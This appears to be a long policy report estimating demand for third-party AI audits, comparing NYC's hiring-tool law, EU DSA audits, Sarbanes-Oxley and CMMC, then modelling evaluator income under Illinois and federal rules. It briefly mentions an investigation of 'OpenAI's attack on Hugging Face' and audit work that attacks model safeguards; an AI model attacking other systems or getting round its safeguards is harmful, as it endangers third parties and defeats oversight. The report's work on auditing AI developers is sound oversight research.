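- the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a US defence department programme for checking contractors' computer security

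### Hiring software in New York City

Since 5 July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using an automated tool to choose between candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. This is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool picks 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women for interviews, the rates are 30% and 18%, and the ratio for women is 0.18 ÷ 0.30, or 0.6. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer could publish the 0.6 and continue to use the tool.

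#### How few employers published an audit

*Null Compliance*, by Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), is the main study of how employers responded to the law. The researchers had 155 students look up 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5% of the total, and 13 notices about the use of automated hiring tools. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

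Wright and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the other 373 employers were breaking the law. Some presumably used no such software. Others may have used it but decided that the law didn't apply, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its output outweighs every other factor in the decision or overrules human judgement. An employer can conclude that its recruiters give the score less weight than that, and it doesn't have to tell anyone.

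Publishing an audit also carries a legal risk, because a reported ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. If an employer publishes nothing, the city can't act until it discovers that the employer uses the software.

#### Fines that the city rarely used

The fines are fairly large in theory. The maximum is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 200 days could owe up to $299,000.

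However, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was bad at finding violations. New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli reviewed its work in December 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), his team found 17 possible violations at 32 companies, while the department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reported that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurate its checks were.

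The comptroller said in an announcement reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) that the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Those are the employers an enforcement agency needs to find. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has committed to most of the recommended changes, so demand for audits may still grow.

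#### A market for simple calculations

Employers don't have to publish what they pay for audits, so there is no reliable average price. Few employers bought audits, so auditors were not in short supply. The law attracted specialists such as BABL AI and Eticas. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes how Eticas collected published audits and built the required tests into software to streamline the work. It also reports problems with the reliability of employers' data and with which demographic groups the tests include.

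An audit that software can largely produce is likely to become cheap. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret the results. An auditor could therefore do much more than run the software, but an employer that only wants to comply has little reason to pay extra for a thorough investigation.

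### Very large online platforms in Europe

The DSA applies to far fewer companies, and the European Commission, rather than the company, decides which ones it covers. The Commission designates each platform or search engine by name once it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Amazon and Zalando disagreed with their designations and had to go to court. A designated company must pay for an independent audit at least once a year, and the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

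All 19 services in the first round published audits in November and December 2024. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations that the auditors had to consider. A year later, the second round covered 23 services, including four for the first time, according to Gjorgjiev (2026) in a magazine from the accounting firm KPMG. Temu, an online marketplace, and XNXX.com, a pornography site, did not publish reports with the others.

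DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) attributes most of the early DSA audits to the large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG, which have enough staff to check 178 obligations. The fees do not seem to have been published. They would help in planning AI audits, because the companies that buy DSA audits are more like frontier developers than the buyers under the other three mandates, and several of them are frontier developers.

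#### Many negative opinions, but few failed obligations

The overall results look severe. In the first round, van Rietschoten, van Beemdelust and Klein Tank (2024) counted negative reports for 18 of the 19 services, all but Wikipedia. In the second round, 19 of the 23 services received negative opinions.

These totals exaggerate the failures because one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. A platform that fails one obligation gets the same overall result as a platform that fails fifty. KPMG (2026) gives a more detailed breakdown:

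| Opinion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Content moderation drew more negative opinions in the second round than any other subject, according to KPMG. The audits did find problems, and the fall from 11% to 6% may mean that platforms fixed many of them or that auditors became more lenient. KPMG sells these audits, so it has an interest in the first explanation, but it also acknowledges that the Commission's investigations limited what auditors could conclude.

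#### The auditor that X replaced

X, the social network, first hired FTI Consulting. FTI's report was relatively critical and gave negative opinions even on matters the Commission was already investigating, including how X managed systemic risks. DSA Observatory writes that this broke with a norm EY, Deloitte and KPMG were trying to establish through an industry group. For the second round, X hired a different auditor, while every other platform kept the one it had.

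X may have had other reasons for switching auditors, but other auditors could easily conclude that a critical report will lose them the client. The DSA's ban on fees that depend on the audit's results did not prevent the switch.

#### What the reports left out

DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reviews most of the first reports and identifies five structural weaknesses. Some auditors left gaps in their coverage and were reluctant to interpret the law. They also did little to assess systemic risks, especially those from recommender systems, the software that chooses what users see. The platforms themselves supplied some of the benchmarks for compliance.

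An audit can reveal very little when the platform defines the benchmark. Suppose a video platform has to reduce the risk that its recommendations harm teenagers, and it defines success as offering a setting that turns recommendations off. The auditor can confirm that the setting exists without finding out whether any teenager uses it. Larkfield's compliance auditor had the same problem with the company's threshold.

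Researchers still know little about how well DSA audits work, according to Solarova and Pecher (2026), who studied how selected audit reports handled the rules on profiling minors, explaining recommendations and using sensitive data to target advertisements. Two rounds of audits have shown that a law can make rich technology companies buy audits every year, but the evidence that those audits make platforms safer is much weaker.

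### Public companies after Sarbanes-Oxley

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, made auditors' existing customers buy more. In particular, larger companies had to have their auditor examine the internal controls meant to prevent errors and fraud in the accounts. The act created few new customers because US public companies had been buying audits of their accounts since the 1930s.

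#### What happened to fees

Combined audit fees at 23 of the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index rose by about 40% in 2004, to $533 million, according to Accounting Today's *Audit Fees Up for DJIA Firms*. That implies the average per company rose from roughly $17 million to $23 million. The percentage rise was nearly twice that of the year before.

The Act also banned auditors from selling nine kinds of non-audit services to the companies they audited. Audits made up about 65% of what the 23 companies paid their audit firms, up from 30% four years earlier. Some of the extra audit income therefore replaced lost consulting income.

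Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed in 2002, leaving only the "Big Four" large audit firms. In *Was it Market Power or Sarbanes-Oxley*, Schwartz and Evans (2011) tracked companies' audit fees over time, controlling for lasting differences between companies, to test whether this concentration explained the rise in fees. They found that concentration raised fees only for the biggest clients, and that the extra demand from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had a far larger effect. If the same is true of AI audits, a mandate that requires more work will raise evaluators' income even in a market with several competitors.

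#### Who got the extra work

The largest firms kept the largest clients. In 2003, GAO, the Government Accountability Office, reported that the Big Four audited over 78% of US public companies, which together made 99% of all public companies' sales. The Accountant's *There is no need to interfere in the increasingly concentrated* relays the office's later figures on how this changed:

- Among companies with revenue below $100 million, the Big Four's share fell from 44% in 2002 to 22% in 2006.
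- Among companies with revenue between $500 million and $1 billion, it fell by only about three percentage points, to 92%.

The big audit firms were probably so busy with Sarbanes-Oxley work for large clients that they had less interest in small ones. Smaller auditors gained clients as a result, but only ones who paid low fees. In its 2008 report, GAO concluded that growth among these smaller firms was unlikely to reduce concentration in the market for large-company audits.

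AI evaluators are unlikely to benefit in the same way. An AI mandate covers only a few very large companies, so the big firms would have no low-fee clients to drop. A small evaluator would have to start with a frontier developer as a client or work as a subcontractor.

#### Inspecting the auditors

Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and most others at least once every three years. Public companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee.

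The board's inspectors still find that many auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. This was true of 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024, though the rate for all audits is probably lower because the board deliberately chooses many risky ones. These firms fell short despite having decades of experience, detailed standards and a regulator that can put them out of business. New AI auditors in Illinois would have none of these, and without inspections nobody would know how many of their opinions lacked evidence.

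### Cybersecurity at US defence contractors

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the best example of a mandate that created a new profession, and of how quickly the government can take away that profession's customers. Since 2017, contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified defence information have had to meet a federal standard with 110 security requirements. The government mostly relied on contractors' own word that they complied. When the defence department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022, all ten were breaking the rules, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*.

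Under CMMC, many of these contractors would have needed a certificate from an authorised assessment organisation to compete for contracts. Assessors would read policies and technical records, interview staff and test some of the security measures. A certificate would last three years. The requirement was due to start on 10 November 2026 and cover all relevant contracts two years later.

#### Whether there were enough assessors

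The Department of Defense expected 76,598 companies to need a CMMC certificate, according to *DoD Suspends CMMC Third Party Certification, Orders 60-Day Review*. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) found that 92 assessment organisations were authorised in December 2025. There were 633 certified assessors, of whom 290 could lead an assessment. An organisation had to pass a government security assessment before it could sell assessments to others, and 14 more were waiting for theirs. ExecutiveGov later reported 103 authorised organisations.

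CMMC certificates came slowly. Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren’t Ready* (2026) reported 279 new certificates in June 2026, the most in any month since the rollout began, for a total of 1,717. That was about 2% of the companies that would eventually need one. Because certificates last three years, assessors would have to issue about 25,500 a year to keep every company certified, nearly eight times the June rate.

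People in the industry disagreed about the cause. CyberSheath, which helps contractors comply, reported that assessors were taking bookings six to nine months ahead. GAO criticised the department for having no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Summit 7, which also sells compliance services, blamed the contractors instead. It estimated in *CMMC Phase 2 Suspended with 60 Day Review. What Happens Next?* that there were enough assessors for about 255 teams, and said that many contractors couldn't pass the preliminary checks.

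Both sides may be right, because there were probably enough assessors for the early demand but far too few for the whole programme. In June, 255 teams would have had to issue only about one certificate each. To certify 25,500 companies a year, each team would have to complete about 100 assessments, or two a week.

#### What companies paid and what assessors received

CSIS gives the official cost estimates for a small contractor. The last column compares the assessor's fee with each total.

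| What the estimate covers | Cost to the company | Assessor's share |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor's fee | About $31,000 | 100% |
| The fee plus the company's own time and preparation | About $102,000 | 30% |
| Total cost of compliance, at the top of the Small Business Administration's range | About $594,000 | 5% |

Most of the money would go to the company's own staff and to suppliers of software and security services. A legislator who hears that a mandate costs $594,000 per company may therefore blame auditors for costs that come mainly from the security rules. An evaluator that used the same figure to forecast its income would get a number nearly 20 times too high.

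If all 76,598 companies had paid $31,000 every three years, assessment organisations would have earned about $790 million a year, or $7.7 million for each of the 103. At that price, the 1,717 certificates issued by July would have brought in about $53 million, or roughly $500,000 for each organisation. These figures are rough because larger contractors pay more, but the actual market was much smaller than the promised one.

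#### The suspension

On 13 July 2026, four months before the deadline, the defence department suspended the requirement. The department, now called the Department of War, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and announced a 60-day review in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). Officials also had to remove requirements for outside assessment from existing contracts and calls for bids, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Assessment organisations had already paid for training and their own security assessments.

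Many contractors welcomed the pause. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told DefenseScoop that more than half of the respondents to its request for comments supported it, although assessors worried about how anyone would prove that contractors were following the rules. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, an October summary of news reports on the 997 responses, describes frequent complaints about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty over which information needs protection. Only some respondents complained about assessors' fees. A task force has discussed a narrower restart, but Hive Systems reported no new deadline.

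Some demand continued despite the pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* covers a survey by Redspin, an assessment company, in which most respondents already had a certificate or were still working towards one. CSIS notes that large contractors often require certificates from their suppliers to reduce their own risk.

Everyone else has gone back to assessing themselves. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August that contractors' scores had reached a record high but that the contractors themselves doubted them.

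### What went with real demand and what went with empty audits

The table compares the rules that most affected demand and quality. For CMMC, it describes the programme as planned before the suspension.

| Mandate | Who decides which companies are covered | Cost of not buying | What counts as a pass | Who got most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | In practice, the employer | Up to $1,500 a day, rarely enforced | No pass mark | Apparently specialists and consultancies |
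| DSA | European Commission | Fine of up to 6% of turnover | The Act's obligations, partly judged by platforms' own benchmarks | EY, Deloitte and KPMG |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Securities law | Possible loss of a stock market listing | Accounting and auditing standards | The Big Four, for large companies |
| CMMC | Defence officials | Loss of contracts | 110 written requirements | About 100 authorised organisations |

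#### Buyers that can't hide

Companies reliably bought audits when someone else decided that they were covered by the mandate. Illinois does fairly well here, because a developer can't dispute its revenue or computing power as easily as an employer can dispute how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. Regulators would also have only a few frontier developers to watch. The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring large developers to register with the government.

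The most effective penalties took away something the company needed. A public company can't file a valid annual report without an audit, so nobody has to catch it. A contractor without a certificate would have lost the bid. New York could fine employers only after discovering a violation, and it discovered almost none. Illinois also relies on fines, but its attorney general would easily notice if one of the few developers covered by the law failed to publish an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring audits of the AI that governments buy, which would add the threat of lost contracts.

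#### Rules that require real work

A clear scope helps auditors plan and buyers compare prices, but it doesn't make an audit thorough. New York's impact ratio is clearly defined, and an auditor can calculate it without speaking to the employer's staff. CMMC's requirements are also clear, but assessors have to conduct interviews and test whether the security measures work. That takes skilled people several days or weeks, so the assessment is worth more and costs more.

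The DSA's duty to manage systemic risk, by contrast, is important but vague, and many auditors avoided the difficult judgements it required. Assessors could do the same under the FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessment, because "acceptable" mitigation is at least as hard to define. Regulations could reduce this risk by listing work that every assessor must do, such as attacking the safeguards and examining a sample of past incidents, even if they leave the final judgement open.

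#### Checks on the auditors

Strong demand doesn't protect quality either. DSA platforms buy an audit every year, but nobody regularly inspects their auditors' work the way the oversight board inspects financial audits. Gujarat's old system had the same weakness, and so would the FRONTIER Act unless regulations required regular rechecks.

#### Who benefits

Large accounting firms dominated when the clients were large and the audit covered many obligations. The Illinois audit fits that description, so independent evaluators could easily lose the work to those firms. CMMC opened the market to about a hundred organisations by authorising any that met its technical and security standards, without requiring a large general audit business. Similar rules for AI audits would help specialists only if the standards tested skills that specialists have and accounting firms mostly lack, such as finding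 ways around a model's safeguards.

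## Estimating how much work a mandate would create

An audit mandate would create a small market. Under mid-range assumptions, the Illinois law would bring specialist evaluators a total of about $2.4 million a year. They would earn about $16 million a year if the FRONTIER Act replaced the Illinois audit, and about $19 million if European model evaluations were added. Nobody has yet sold an audit under any of these rules, so the true figures could be several times higher or lower.

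### The formula

For each kind of audit, the yearly income of specialist evaluators is

N × f × P × s

where:

- N is the number of developers that must buy the audit
- f is the number of audits each developer buys in a year
- P is the price of one audit
- s is the share of that price that goes to specialists

Specialists' total income is the sum of what they would earn from each kind of audit. If Larkfield and four other developers each bought one $1 million audit a year and 30% of the money went to specialists, the specialists would earn 5 × 1 × $1 million × 0.3, or $1.5 million a year.

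"Specialists" here means organisations that mainly test AI models or review AI developers, such as Apollo Research or SecureBio. Their share, s, includes what they earn as subcontractors. Without s, the formula gives the size of the whole market, including what accounting and consulting firms earn.

### How many developers

The table lists the companies most likely to meet the legal thresholds. The figures come from company accounts and announcements, except those for OpenAI, SpaceX and ByteDance, which come from press reports. Some are a year or two old, but they only need to show which side of a threshold each company is on.

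| Company | Yearly revenue | Evidence of AI spending | Included in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | $403 billion (2025) | $91 billion of capital spending in 2025 | All estimates |
| Meta | $201 billion (2025) | $72 billion of capital spending in 2025 | All estimates |
| OpenAI | About $13 billion (2025) | $6.7 billion on research and development in half a year | All estimates |
| Anthropic | $14 billion a year, at its February 2026 pace | Agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft | All estimates |
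| SpaceX, owner of xAI | About $15 billion (2025) | xAI spent about $1 billion a month in 2025 | All estimates |
| Microsoft | $282 billion (year to June 2025) | $88 billion of capital spending that year | Middle and high |
| Amazon | $717 billion (2025) | About $130 billion of capital spending in 2025 | Middle and high |
| Nvidia | $131 billion (year to January 2025) | $13 billion on research and development that year | High |
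| Alibaba | $137 billion (year to March 2025) | Pledged $53 billion over three years | High |
| ByteDance | About $155 billion (2024) | Planned about $23 billion of capital spending for 2026 | High |
| Mistral | Forecast more than €1 billion for 2026 | Planned about €1 billion of investment in 2026 | High, except as a very large developer |

Capital spending overstates the spending the FRONTIER Act would count, because it includes computers used only to serve customers. However, most of these companies would exceed the Act's $10 billion threshold even if only a small part of their capital spending counted.

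Computing power is harder to establish, since companies rarely publish how much they used to train a model. The low estimate assumes that only the first five companies have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The middle estimate assumes that Microsoft and Amazon will have done so by 2028, and the high estimate that the other four will too. This gives:

| Threshold | Low | Middle | High |
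|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, large developer | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | 5 | 7 | 10 |

The three thresholds cover almost the same companies. Training a frontier model costs so much that nearly every company that does it is very large by the federal definition, so very few developers are large but not very large.

Some companies could train dangerous models without being covered by either law, because both laws apply only to companies with enough revenue as well as enough computing power. A company with no customers has almost no revenue. Brundage and colleagues point out that Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, does not prioritise releasing its models.

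Illinois should soon publish a list that replaces these guesses. The Illinois General Assembly text requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency from 1 January 2027, and the agency must publish the names of those that file.

#### Models and developers

A developer needs only one Illinois audit a year, however many models it has, so demand depends on the number of developers rather than models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the first model above 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025. It projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. An evaluator that multiplied its fee by 30 models instead of seven developers would overestimate demand by a factor of about four.

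### What an audit would cost

The price of an audit is people × weeks × the weekly rate per person, plus the cost of computing and security. Eight people working ten weeks at $12,000 a week each would cost $960,000 in labour. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic took a small team eleven weeks, so ten weeks seems reasonable for an audit that also has to examine records and interview staff.

#### The weekly rate

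AVERI's budget gives a rough check on the rate. Fortune reported that the nonprofit was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years. If each person works 46 weeks a year, that is about $10,100 per person per working week, including overheads.

An evaluator has to charge more than its staff cost because it can't bill for the weeks they spend training, developing tests and waiting for contracts to start. With AVERI's costs and a weekly rate of $12,000, an evaluator would break even only if it billed clients for 84% of its staff's working weeks. The low estimate uses $10,000, which would leave donors covering part of the cost, and the high estimate uses $15,000.

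#### Computing

An estimate based only on labour could be far too low. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of credits for running OpenAI's models. At $12,000 a week each, the three investigators' labour for six days on site would have cost about $43,000, roughly a ninth of the computing cost. Including the time spent writing the report, which ran to 91 pages according to Platformer, would narrow the gap.

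OpenAI supplied those credits free. Credits don't add to what evaluators can spend on salaries, whether developers supply them or evaluators buy them. If developers supply them under a mandate, evaluators will charge less but also spend less, so they won't be any poorer. If evaluators have to buy them, part of the audit fee will go back to the company being audited.

#### Assumed prices

Every number in this table is an assumption. "Security" includes locked rooms, dedicated laptops, staff vetting and insurance. The assessment price covers one six-monthly report and the monitoring that leads up to it.

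| Kind of work | Estimate | People × weeks × rate | Computing | Security | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Low | 4 × 8 × $10,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $350,000 |
| | Middle | 8 × 10 × $12,000 | $100,000 | $90,000 | $1.15 million |
| | High | 10 × 12 × $15,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $2.4 million |
| Adequacy assessment | Low | 5 × 10 × $10,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $650,000 |
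| | Middle | 8 × 15 × $12,000 | $400,000 | $160,000 | $2 million |
| | High | 16 × 15 × $15,000 | $1 million | $400,000 | $5 million |
| European model evaluation | Low | 3 × 4 × $10,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $150,000 |
| | Middle | 5 × 6 × $12,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 | $500,000 |
| | High | 6 × 10 × $15,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 | $1.4 million |

The cost of compliance depends on how auditors interpret the law. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, expects AI auditors to check whether safeguards work, as well as whether the right documents exist. An auditor who did both would need more testers and more computing power than one who only read the records.

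#### Published estimates

Brundage and colleagues published cost estimates for three groups of audits, which they describe as loose and very uncertain:

- $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, which offers limited assurance and takes a few weeks to a few months
- about $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit, which takes at least several months
- several million dollars a year for AAL-3 or AAL-4, with continuous access and specialised technical checks

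The assumed prices fit these fairly well. A compliance audit costs about as much as AAL-1 at the low price and about as much as AAL-2 at the middle price. Two assessments at the middle price would cost $4 million a year, which matches "several million", although the FRONTIER Act doesn't require AAL-3 assurance.

This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the estimates are not prices that anyone has paid, although some of the paper's contributors work for METR and Apollo Research and know what evaluations cost. Brundage and colleagues add that automation could make audits cheaper over time, though auditors might spend the savings on more computing.

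### How much specialists would receive

Large firms would take part of every fee. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) compares six kinds of reviewer, including accounting firms, evaluation firms and law firms. It rates the Big Four accounting firms high on risk management, compliance reviews, reputation and handling sensitive information, but low on AI expertise. It rates evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo high on AI expertise and reputation, but low on compliance reviews, which they had never done. This suggests that evaluation firms would get less than half of the money from compliance audits.

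Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example with an accounting firm as lead and an evaluation firm as subcontractor. *AI Audits*, a memo comparing European rules with 2025 state bills, recommends the same arrangement, plus a security firm when the audit covers infrastructure. The security firm might then take some of the technical work that AI specialists hope to win.

Specialists could do better if the big accounting firms aren't interested. Homewood and colleagues warn that the Big Four might find the market too small to justify the risk to their reputations. Seven mid-priced Illinois audits would cost about $8 million in total, or roughly 0.01% of Deloitte's yearly revenue.

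The cases below use these shares, which are also assumptions:

| Kind of work | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Adequacy assessment | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| European model evaluation | 70% | 80% | 90% |

### Case 1: Illinois alone

Each large developer must buy one audit a year.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Audits per year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
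| Price | $350,000 | $1.15 million | $2.4 million |
| Whole market | $1.75 million | $8.05 million | $26.4 million |
| Specialists' share | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| **Specialists' income** | **$175,000** | **$2.4 million** | **$15.8 million** |

The low and high columns put every input at its extreme together, which is unlikely, so they mark the edges of what is plausible.

Even the middle figure may overstate what the law adds. Five of the seven developers, all but Microsoft and Amazon, have already promised to hire external auditors in 2026. If those five would have kept buying audits of the same quality every year anyway, the Illinois law would create only two new customers, and specialists would gain 2 × $1.15 million × 0.3, or about $690,000 a year. But the promise is voluntary and covers only 2026, so some of the other five audits should also be counted as work created by the law.

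More state laws would not add much auditing work. A 2025 Michigan bill, HB 4668, would also require yearly audits, but *AI Audits* explains how a developer could satisfy several states with one set of evidence and one audit a year. Larkfield's auditor might charge a little extra for a Michigan appendix, but it wouldn't have to repeat its interviews.

### Case 2: the FRONTIER Act replaces the Illinois audit

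In this case, Congress passes the July text of the U.S. House bill, and the first licences have been in place long enough for every duty to apply. Illinois accepts the federal audit as equivalent to its own, so each developer still buys only one compliance audit a year.

Very large developers also buy adequacy assessments. The low and middle estimates use the legal minimum of two a year, and the high estimate allows for a third. The IVO can choose to report more often, which gives it some control over how much its client must buy. This could cause disputes about fees unless the contract sets a fixed yearly price.

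| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audits, whole market | $1.75 million | $8.05 million | $26.4 million |
| Very large developers | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Assessments per year | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Price per assessment | $650,000 | $2 million | $5 million |
| Assessments, whole market | $6.5 million | $28 million | $150 million |
| Specialists' income from compliance audits | $175,000 | $2.4 million | $15.8 million |
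| Specialists' income from assessments | $1.95 million | $14 million | $105 million |
| **Specialists' total income** | **$2.1 million** | **$16.4 million** | **$120.8 million** |

The assessments produce about 85% of the specialists' income in the middle estimate. They cost more than compliance audits, developers buy them more often, and a larger share of the work requires people who can test models. An evaluator deciding which federal provision to support should therefore care much more about section 5 than about section 4(c).

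The total could be lower if one organisation did both the audit and the assessments, because it could read Larkfield's records just once. If that halved the price of every compliance audit, specialists would earn about $1.2 million less. The total could be higher if Illinois rejected the narrower federal audit, because developers would then need some extra work to satisfy the state, though probably not a second full audit.

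### Case 3: the FRONTIER Act plus European evaluations

The European Code of Practice adds model evaluations by outsiders. The middle estimate counts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, which have all signed at least the code's safety chapter, according to *AI Audits*. The low estimate leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, in case their own models don't carry "systemic risk". The high estimate adds Meta, which might use outside evaluators even without signing the code.

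The number of evaluations depends on how often developers release models that are not "similarly safe" to earlier ones. Epoch AI projects about 30 models in roughly two years, which is about 15 a year, or about two for each of seven developers. The middle estimate therefore assumes two evaluations per developer each year, the low estimate one, and the high estimate four.

Many of these tests would overlap with the federal assessments. If an IVO has just tested whether Larkfield's new model can break into hospital networks, Larkfield could include the results in its report to European officials. The amount of extra work would depend on timing, because a developer needs the European evaluation when it releases a model, and the next federal report may be months away. The low estimate assumes that 20% of the European work is new, the middle estimate 50%, and the high estimate 80%.

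| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Evaluations per year | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Price | $150,000 | $500,000 | $1.4 million |
| Cost if nothing overlapped | $750,000 | $7 million | $44.8 million |
| Part that is new work | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| New European market | $150,000 | $3.5 million | $35.8 million |
| Specialists' income from Europe | $105,000 | $2.8 million | $32.3 million |
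| Specialists' income from case 2 | $2.1 million | $16.4 million | $120.8 million |
| **Specialists' total income** | **$2.2 million** | **$19.2 million** | **$153.1 million** |

The Code also recommends regular outside reviews of developers' security. The table leaves these out because ordinary cybersecurity firms already sell them, and many developers would buy them even without the Code.

If the FRONTIER Act never passed, the European evaluations would overlap much less with other work. With no overlap, specialists would earn $5.6 million from Europe in the middle estimate, more than twice what they would earn from Illinois.

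### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values. It shows specialists' yearly income.

| Input changed | Illinois alone, low to high | FRONTIER Act, low to high |
|---|---|---|
| None (middle estimate) | $2.4 million | $16.4 million |
| Number of developers | $1.7 million to $3.8 million | $11.7 million to $23.8 million |
| Assessments per year | Not applicable | $16.4 million to $23.4 million |
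| Specialists' share | $0.8 million to $4.8 million | $9.2 million to $24.4 million |
| Price | $0.7 million to $5.0 million | $5.3 million to $40.0 million |

The price of each audit matters most in both cases, because the amount of work in an audit can vary greatly. The number of developers can't vary much, since so few companies can afford to train these models, though it gets more attention in debates over thresholds.

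If each federal assessment took eight people 30 weeks instead of 15, specialists would earn about $10 million more a year. If a change in the thresholds exempted two developers, specialists would lose less than half that amount. Regulations that list the tests every assessor must run would therefore affect evaluators' income more than a modest change in the thresholds. If the regulations specified few tests, developers could look for the cheapest acceptable audit, and the market would be closer to the low estimate.

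For Illinois, the specialists' share of the audit fee matters almost as much as the size of the fee. The law doesn't require a separate technical expert, so an accounting firm that hired its own AI staff could keep the whole fee.

### Comparison with evaluators' budgets

In the middle estimate, the Illinois law would give all specialists combined less than a third of the $8.2 million that METR alone spent in the year covered by its tax filing. The FRONTIER Act would give them about twice that amount.

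Converting the money into jobs gives a clearer picture of capacity. In the middle estimate for the FRONTIER Act:

1. Seven compliance audits take 80 person-weeks each, or 560 in total.
2. Fourteen assessments take 120 person-weeks each, or 1,680 in total.
3. Together they take 2,240 person-weeks, enough to occupy about 49 people who each work 46 weeks a year.
4. If specialists do the same share of the work as they receive of the money, about 22 of those people work for specialists.

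Brundage and colleagues put Apollo's staff at roughly 15 to 20, so the mandate would pay for about one more organization of that size. Even in the high estimate, it would pay for only about 127 specialists. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million (about $88 million) a year, which is more than five times what specialists would earn from the FRONTIER Act in the middle estimate.

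The totals are small, but they could change a small evaluator's prospects. A specialist that did the technical half of the assessments for two developers would earn $4 million a year, enough to pay for computing, security and a team of perhaps six or seven testers. If ten evaluators divided the work equally, each would get about $1.6 million, which may be too little to maintain a full set of tests for a frontier model.

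Finding enough people looks manageable under the middle estimate, since Brundage and colleagues put the specialist workforce at a few hundred. They also think evaluators could probably cover the whole industry at the lower assurance levels but could not immediately meet demand for the highest. But most of these specialists already have jobs, many in government.

### Comparison with developers' spending

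Developers could easily afford the audits. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would pay $1.15 million for a compliance audit and $4 million for two assessments in the middle estimate, a total of $5.15 million a year. Even a company at the federal threshold spends an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI development, so the audits would cost it about 0.15% of that. A company just over the Illinois threshold would pay about 0.23% of its yearly revenue.

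These percentages leave out the developer's own time. Cooley advises companies to improve their documentation and governance well before the first Illinois audit, and that work will cost money that doesn't go to auditors. If twenty Larkfield employees each spent four weeks answering the auditor's questions, at $15,000 per employee per week, Larkfield would spend another $1.2 million, slightly more than the audit fee.

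Because the cost is so low, a drafter who wants thorough audits can require more work. Brundage and colleagues note that even a small levy on developers could pay for a large expansion of auditing. If seven very large developers each spent $3.3 billion a year on AI development, a levy of 0.5% would raise about $117 million. That would pay for the middle version of all the federal audits and assessments three times over.

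### Forecasts of an "AI assurance market"

Some forecasts of the market for checking AI systems are far larger. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that 524 firms in the country supplied AI assurance, employed 12,572 people and contributed about £1 billion a year to the economy. It suggested this contribution could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035.

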